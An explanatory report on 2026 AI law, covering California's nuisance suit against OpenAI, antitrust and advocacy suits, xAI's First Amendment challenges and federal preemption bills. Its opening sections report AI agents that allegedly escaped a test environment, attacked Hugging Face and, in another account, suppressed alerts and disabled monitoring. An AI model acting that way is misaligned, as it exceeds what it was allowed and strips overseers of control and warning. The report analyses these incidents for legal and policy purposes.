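In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew could carry out cyberattacks, then tested them in an environment with known flaws. He says that in the weeks before the July attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI has also told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

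The state also accuses OpenAI of deception, because the company had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its own safety framework. The alleged failure resembles a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. But the complaint's title cites the UCL and the nuisance statute, which let a judge impose penalties and order the company to change its conduct.

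The state wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, OpenAI's profits from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Each entity would owe $200,000 for eighty losses of control, or $44 million if the judge counted each of the about 17,600 separate actions the agents took against Hugging Face. Penalties for misleading statements could add far more. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

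OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack. If other labs have the same problem, that may be a reason to sue them too, but it does not show that OpenAI's testing was safe.

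Boone says the state wants to make OpenAI change its business practices, not stop its work altogether. A judge could, for example, forbid tests of hacking ability until the company had isolated its agents from the internet. Such an order would regulate one company's conduct, but it could halt some development until OpenAI met its conditions.

Florida has also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* shows that the claim concerns the marketing and sale of ChatGPT, so it does not test whether training or internal experiments can be a nuisance.

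### Standing to sue

A plaintiff needs standing, a legal right to bring the case. California's Attorney General has it automatically, because the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and nuisance statute authorize him to sue on the public's behalf. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the UCL has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging.

The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. That may be enough to let them sue in a California court. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. Public Citizen, which works on many issues, can plausibly show that AI took staff away from other work. The Alliance for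 Secure AI may find this harder, since it normally works on the dangers of AI. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group cannot create standing to sue just by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

### Proof of imminent harm

An injunction prevents future harm, so a past accident doesn't justify one unless something similar is likely to happen again. California has good evidence of this, because more than 80 losses of control suggest a pattern. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI's best answer is that its new safeguards work, and the state can test that claim by demanding records.

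The state still has to show that the danger affects the public and not just a few companies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks, but these harms are only predicted. The attack on Hugging Face did real damage to one company, and a judge may doubt that it amounted to a public nuisance.

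The advocacy groups have a much harder task, because the worst harm they describe has never happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical of suits to prevent an AI catastrophe. In 2008, two men brought a similar suit in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury.

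The AI suit differs from the collider case because the physicists who built the collider said it was safe, while the heads of several AI companies say their technology could be catastrophic. A judge can generally use a chief executive's statements as evidence against his company. But an estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes badly does not specify when a disaster would happen or which model would cause it. The groups would do better to emphasize the break-ins, which are smaller harms but have happened repeatedly.

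### Causation

California can trace the attack on Hugging Face directly to OpenAI, whose models carried it out from the company's research environment. The groups, however, must make a separate case against each of five companies. The incidents in their opening paragraph involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so Google, Meta and SpaceX can ask what they did wrong.

If the feared harm is a biological weapon, a criminal would also have to misuse the model, and courts have often refused to hold a company responsible for what others do with its product. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid sales. AI companies can also argue that stopping them would not prevent a catastrophe, because developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, would continue.

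### Judges and technical policy

Even if the groups prove their case, a judge may be reluctant to set AI policy. California courts can decline to issue a UCL injunction that would require them to decide complex economic policy or closely supervise a company for years. The U.S. Supreme Court expressed a similar concern in 2011, when it refused to let states use federal nuisance law to cap power plants' carbon emissions. Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Court thought an expert agency was better suited to it than individual judges. No agency has that job for AI, so the comparison is weaker, but a judge would also have less technical help.

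An injunction must also be specific enough for a company to know what would violate it. If a judge banned "new frontier models," for example, it would be unclear whether a company could train an old model further to fix a security flaw. The judge would need a definition, probably a computing threshold like the one in SB 53, and an expert to check compliance.

Courts have stopped research before, but usually on narrower grounds. In 1984, a federal judge blocked University of California scientists from releasing genetically modified bacteria in a field. Federal law required the government to study the environmental risks before approving the test, and it had not done so adequately, so the judge did not have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. An appeals court kept the block on that experiment but lifted a broader ban on approving similar ones. Private AI developers need no federal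 approval to train a model, so groups asking courts to halt AI development have no such federal review to challenge.

California's suit fits this pattern better because a judge could order OpenAI to do the monitoring it had promised without deciding how fast AI should advance. Even without an injunction, the suit could produce useful information. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and the judge can now order the company to hand over more.

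The state also has a financial advantage because it doesn't have to post a bond. A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally post one to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. For a freeze on five of the largest AI companies, the bond could run to billions of dollars, which no nonprofit could afford. If the state shows that it will probably win under the UCL, the court also presumes that the harm to the public without an injunction would outweigh the harm to the defendant from one, though OpenAI could rebut this. The groups could avoid the bond by waiting for a permanent injunction, but the companies might train several generations of models before the trial ended.

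### The antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown

Another lawsuit accuses AI companies of agreeing to develop AI too slowly. On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

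The alleged agreement dates mainly from September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement. The subscribers argue that a slowdown gives them less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

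The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. People who prove that such an agreement cost them money can recover three times their losses. If AI companies agreed to a slowdown that made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of 10 million customers, those customers would lose $120 million a year, and the companies would owe them $360 million for each year.

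The plaintiffs must first prove that the companies made an agreement. Rivals may lawfully act alike, and four executives can praise an idea on the same day without having agreed to anything. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 but resumed on October 1, which does not look like a lasting agreement. If the companies did agree on a pace, however, good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. An agreement to share safety tests would be easier to defend than one to train fewer models.

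Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let the companies discuss safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Federal prosecutors can promise not to bring a case, but private subscribers could still sue. Only Congress can remove that right, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

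A government rule avoids this risk because each company obeys the law separately and does not need a deal with its rivals. A court order also avoids it, but a joint settlement of the advocacy groups' suit could create it if the five companies used the settlement to agree on a common pace. Congress can write an antitrust exception into federal law. States can restrict competition themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 1943 that the Sherman Act does not forbid it. That case concerned a California program that limited how many raisins growers could sell, and the same reasoning should protect a state cap on research computing from antitrust claims. But a state cannot protect a private pact simply by approving it. The state must have a clear policy of replacing competition with regulation, and its officials must actively supervise what the companies do.

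## Constitutional limits on state AI laws: xAI's challenge to California

The Constitution limits state AI laws even when Congress has not overridden them. The First Amendment restricts laws that force a company to publish information, and the Dormant Commerce Clause restricts laws that interfere with trade between states. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, is challenging a California law on training data under the First Amendment. A lower court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and an appeals court had not yet ruled at the end of November.

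### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used. The text of the law, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists 12 topics for the summary, including:

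- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets further the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a range;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies and, unlike SB 53, no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets.

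AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which California is also using against OpenAI. The summaries companies have posted so far are very general. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. xAI's summary names similarly broad groups, so an illustrator cannot learn from it whether Grok trained on her drawings.

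### xAI's claims and the March 2026 ruling

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the company wants a federal court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently forbid the state to enforce it. xAI makes three claims. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that the law is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint's description of the datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public."

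A precedent helps xAI's trade secret claim. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because publication would have destroyed the value of their secret recipes. Those companies could point to particular recipes, whereas California says that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

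Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. Federal courts normally require a company seeking one to show that it is likely to win its case. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He also criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

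The law firm Jones Walker points out that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI could still win with better evidence, such as a confidential statement that identifies a particular dataset and explains how a competitor could benefit from knowing about it.

### First Amendment tests for compelled disclosure

Judges use three main tests for laws that make a business disclose information, and the choice of test often decides the case.

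xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a state to pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail this test.

Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on commercial speech, such as advertising. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Bernal used this test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech.

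The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe him no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product or service if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unduly burdensome.

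Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, wants the court to apply *Zauderer*. The nonprofit compares the summaries to ingredient labels on food, and notes that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing. xAI argues that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertisements. That argument is weak in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In 2019 that court used *Zauderer* to uphold a Berkeley rule that made phone retailers tell customers about radiation guidelines, even though the rule was not meant to correct a deception.

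Two other Ninth Circuit decisions on disclosure laws reached opposite outcomes. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith's opinion ruled against a California law that required large social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on divisive political subjects. In 2025, the court upheld an Oregon law that required drug manufacturers to report information about their prices, including facts they would rather have kept private.

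Most of AB 2013 is closer to the Oregon law because it requires facts, such as the number of data points in a dataset, rather than opinions. The comparison with *X Corp.* is strongest for the questions about purpose, especially why a developer cleaned its data. A developer may remove political or racist material, and Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to chatbots that he considers politically biased, so an explanation of what xAI removed and why could be quite controversial. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says there is no controversy about why a developer cleaned its data. A court could block the questions about purpose and leave the rest of the law in force.

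### The Ninth Circuit appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. California says the summaries help people compare AI systems and see where biases may come from. The state told the court that this transparency is "an important governmental interest," according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

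Her question points to a difficulty for California. Summaries of a few general sentences, if the law allows them, would reveal few secrets but do little for consumers. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade secret claim.

Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so the judges could rule for California because xAI has offered little evidence, without deciding which test applies to AI disclosures.

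Simpson warns that the case could eventually invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the country. A ruling that applied strict scrutiny to all such disclosures would put SB 53 at serious risk. That ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there could adopt its reasoning. A ruling against only the questions about purpose would do much less damage, because most of SB 53's disclosures concern what a developer does about safety.

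### The Justice Department's filings in Colorado and Minnesota

The US Justice Department has supported xAI against two other states. The first was Colorado, whose 2024 law SB 24-205 would have required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when companies use AI in decisions about things such as jobs, housing and loans. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, raising six constitutional claims, including one under the Commerce Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

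On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the suit. It had never before intervened in a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex, which the department considered forced discrimination, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

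Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because legislators might change the law before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*). A magistrate judge then suspended enforcement (HR Dive, 2026). By July the state had repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), and no judge had decided whether it was constitutional. The suit may have encouraged the repeal, but legislators were already considering changes.

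The equal protection argument does not threaten laws like SB 53, which have nothing to do with race or sex, but an argument based on interstate commerce could. Following an executive order by President Trump, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force, whose founding memo lists interference with interstate commerce as a ground for suing states. But in Colorado the department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

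On July 27, 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its opinion in a case, but did not join the suit, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On September 4, the judge denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

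### The Dormant Commerce Clause

The Supreme Court has long held that Congress's power over interstate commerce also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted. Some justices, notably Clarence Thomas, reject the doctrine because it does not appear in the Constitution's text. Congress can lift the limit by authorizing the states to act.

A judge first asks whether the state law discriminates against business from other states. Laws that do almost always fail. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that banned most waste from other states but left the state's landfills open to local waste. In 1986, the Court made a rare exception and let Maine ban imports of live baitfish, because the fish could carry parasites that threatened Maine's wild fish and inspectors had no practical way to test for them.

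If a law treats local and outside businesses alike, judges usually apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which the law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know they came from Arizona. The Court ruled for the grower, which already packed them in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant.

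The last question is whether the state is regulating activity outside its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects other states, since many state laws do. The Court rejected a broad reading of older decisions that seemed to forbid any state law whose practical effect was to control business in other states. The case concerned California's ban on the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states bear most of the cost, but the producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

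The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four. Four justices thought they had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but voted against them because she believed judges cannot weigh financial costs against a moral interest in animal welfare. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others would have let the claim continue. Six of the nine justices were willing to use *Pike* balancing in such a case, so a company with strong evidence about costs has a real argument.

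The pork decision also does not let a state regulate business elsewhere that has no connection to the state. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that made residents pay artists a 5% royalty on art they resold in other states. The pork decision may have weakened that precedent, but a company based in California could still cite it against California limits on computers in Texas.

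### The 1983 nuclear case

A state's reasons for a moratorium can determine whether courts uphold it. The clearest example is *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. The moratorium was to last until there was a proven way to dispose of spent fuel.

The Court said a moratorium based on safety would have been invalid because Congress had reserved that subject for the federal government. California said its purpose was economic. Without a way to dispose of spent fuel, a plant's storage pools could fill up and force it to close, and customers would pay for electricity it never produced. A report by a state legislative committee supported this explanation. The justices accepted it and declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for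 the same bill for different reasons.

Courts do not always accept a state's claim that a law has an economic purpose. In 2013, a federal appeals court struck down two Vermont laws that helped the legislature close the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant. The state cited energy policy, but recordings of legislative debates showed that lawmakers were worried about radiation and had discussed avoiding the word "safety." A state that wants to rely on economic reasons needs to study the economics before it acts.

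If Congress created a federal safety regime for AI, California's proposed cap on self-improving AI would be much more vulnerable to preemption than New York's data center pause, because the name of the California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, suggests a safety purpose. Purpose can also matter under the Dormant Commerce Clause. A court may treat a state's halt as discriminatory if the state imposed it to protect local firms from outside competitors, even if its text applies to everyone.

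### How four kinds of state law would fare

A data center pause is the easiest of these measures to defend. It applies to land and buildings inside the state, requires no one to publish anything, and treats in-state and out-of-state developers the same. Under *Pike*, its burden on other states is small because companies can build elsewhere. A landowner could argue that the pause is a taking that requires compensation, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that moratoriums totaling 32 months on building around Lake Tahoe were not automatically takings. A pause with no end date is somewhat riskier. Opponents of New York's order may do better under state law, by arguing that the governor needed the legislature's approval.

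A requirement to publish a safety framework is also fairly defensible in court. Posting one document online places little burden on interstate commerce, so the main legal risk is a First Amendment challenge. SB 53 requires large developers to state at what point they would consider a model's abilities potentially catastrophic. An opponent would call that a compelled opinion on a disputed subject and cite *X Corp.* The opponent could also cite a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

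California has a good argument that SB 53 differs from the glyphosate warning, because the state wrote that warning, whereas developers write their own safety frameworks and can say that they consider a risk remote. Its argument for distinguishing *X Corp.* is less certain, since the companies in that case also wrote their own reports. SB 53 would be safest if a court read it as requiring developers to disclose facts, such as which tests they run and what they do with the results. Because SB 53 has a redaction clause, a trade secret claim against it would also be harder to win than one against AB 2013.

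A state that bans training within its borders would have a reasonable but less predictable case. The ban would not discriminate if it covered every developer. Companies could still train models in other states, which keeps the burden on interstate commerce low but also reduces the local benefit, because a dangerous model trained in Nevada could harm Californians just as easily. The state would still have the advantage under *Pike*, since the burden has to be clearly excessive relative to the local benefit.

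Developers would probably also challenge a training ban under the First Amendment. They could argue that a language model is a tool for producing speech, like the newspaper paper and ink that Minnesota taxed until the Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983. The state would answer that it was restricting a dangerous use of computers, regardless of what the model might later produce. Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, but they have not settled whether training a model is protected. A judge who saw the ban as a rule about conduct would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny.

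The ban would be much harder to defend in court if it also covered a company's work in other states. SB 27's cap on research computing, for example, would apply to many computers outside California. Developers would compare the cap to the art royalty. California could reply that the companies direct this research from offices in the state, which is a closer connection to California than an art seller's residence there.

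Whether a state could ban the sale of models trained elsewhere would depend heavily on how it wrote the ban. If it let local developers sell models but refused equivalent ones from other states, courts would almost certainly strike down the ban as discrimination against interstate commerce. The exception that let Maine ban imported baitfish would not help, because a model is not more dangerous for having been trained in another state.

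A state could instead ban the sale of any model whose developer skipped certain safety tests, wherever the training took place. Such a law would closely resemble the pork law. California also bans force-feeding ducks to make foie gras and selling foie gras made that way, even if it comes from out of state, and the Ninth Circuit has upheld the sales ban.

Opponents would still have a serious argument under *Pike*. Unlike a pork producer, which can keep separate herds for California, a developer can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state, and it can't keep a downloadable model out of just one. The state would reply that a developer can run the tests once and sell the same model everywhere. That works if only one state has such a rule or if several states accept the same tests. But if California and New York each demanded a different version of the same model, the burden would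 be far greater, and given the close vote in the pork case, a court might well rule for the developers.

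## Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

Since 2025, members of Congress and President Trump have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI law. The first attempt would have frozen nearly all state AI rules without replacing them. Later bills would override fewer state laws and add federal safety duties, so the dispute is now mostly about how strict those duties should be and whether states may go further.

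### The ten-year freeze of 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

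The freeze included no federal safety requirements to replace the state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which opposes preemption, warned that both the House and Senate versions would block frontier safety laws, such as New York's RAISE Act (then a bill), and many other rules on algorithms.

The freeze was in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But everything in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband money. They then negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. That margin overstates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had led the push for the freeze, voted to remove it once the deal had failed. By September 2026 he was negotiating another bill to override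 state laws.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans next tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, despite a backlash from Republican governors, and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard," as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts. The order used several kinds of pressure against the states:

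- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to leftover money from a $42 billion broadband program, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws.
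- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress. It was to leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, and the states' own use of AI.

A leaked draft of the executive order attacked SB 53 by name, calling the law's concern about catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion," according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The signed order omitted that passage and criticized only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

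The order could not preempt state laws by itself, and the other measures it relies on are fairly weak. The Justice Department has since supported xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota, but a court can strike down a state law only if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. An agency generally needs authority from Congress to put conditions on grants, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband program. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, so it would have trouble showing that Congress also gave it power over AI safety reports.

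Despite the threats, New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. These are two of the most important state laws on frontier AI. States enacted slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, but the order is only one possible reason.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and preempted California's AB 2013 on training data and part of its law on watermarks. Roll Call's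 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between "federalized" and preempted laws.

In exchange, developers would have had national duties that closely resembled SB 53's, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports within 15 days. Large developers would also have needed an audit every six months from an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would have judged whether a developer followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate, a stronger check than Illinois's. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general who opted in could have helped enforce the rules.

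*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have ended both the audit rules and the preemption after three years. States could then have enforced their own laws again, but the audits would have ended unless Congress renewed them.

On June 12, a week after the draft's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The department used a law that Congress had written for other purposes and gave Anthropic no hearing first, which showed why the federal government needed clearer rules. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, considers the draft's federal safety rules the best anyone had proposed, but he opposed the draft as written because it preempted too much state law.

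### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. The preemption clause has no end date.

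The bill would fix several weaknesses in the state laws. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by promising almost nothing. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The bill also defines a large developer partly by how much it spends on AI. A company with $60 million in revenue over three years would have the heavier duties if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Under SB 53, a company has the heavier duties only if its revenue exceeds $500 million in a single year.

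Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessments. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would let a verifier accept some danger in exchange for medical or economic gains, but experts have no reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk. A company could also claim very large benefits to offset a risk it had not reduced.

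The bill would give the federal government a shutdown power that the sponsors' summary of the June draft did not mention. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending danger on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to let the developer respond first, but could act immediately if the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. A company that disobeyed would risk penalties of $10 million a day.

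Federal officials could use only the emergency power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another improvised order like the one against Fable 5, at least on those grounds. The definition of "imminent" would also be very important, because officials worried about a slower danger could not use the emergency power.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

By September 2026, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were working on another bill. They had not published its text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes some of the terms, which Reuters had learned. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe,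 and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, though the senators had not said publicly which ones or for how long. They were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. The senators had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

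In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October, Politico obtained the company's own draft bill, which Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would preempt the three state frontier AI laws but preserve child safety laws.

The federal duties in that draft were much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But they would not need a license, and the department could not set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would not have to defer to its technical judgment.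 The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a critic's objection that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Hashim acknowledges that Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research. But the draft would also have stopped states and their courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary officials, and Anthropic had reason to want that after the Fable 5 order. Removing the states' emergency powers at the same time is harder to justify.

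*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said Anthropic's draft bill did not include everything the company wanted in law. He conceded that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replied that lawmakers treat a company's draft as the list of what it is asking for.

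The proposals differ as follows:

| | State laws that would fall | State laws that would survive | Length of preemption | Federal duties or powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House freeze (May 2025) | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | General laws and laws that make AI easier to use | 10 years | None |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws that specifically regulate model development | General laws, common-law claims, rules on release and use | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months |
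| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports | Child safety laws, rules on use, most others | No end date | Similar duties with federal minimums, plus emergency orders |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Duty of care, power to block a release |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier safety laws, and suspensions over catastrophic risk | Child safety and some other laws | No end date reported | Outside evaluations, blocks by court order |

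### Would SB 53, a shutdown order or a data center pause survive?

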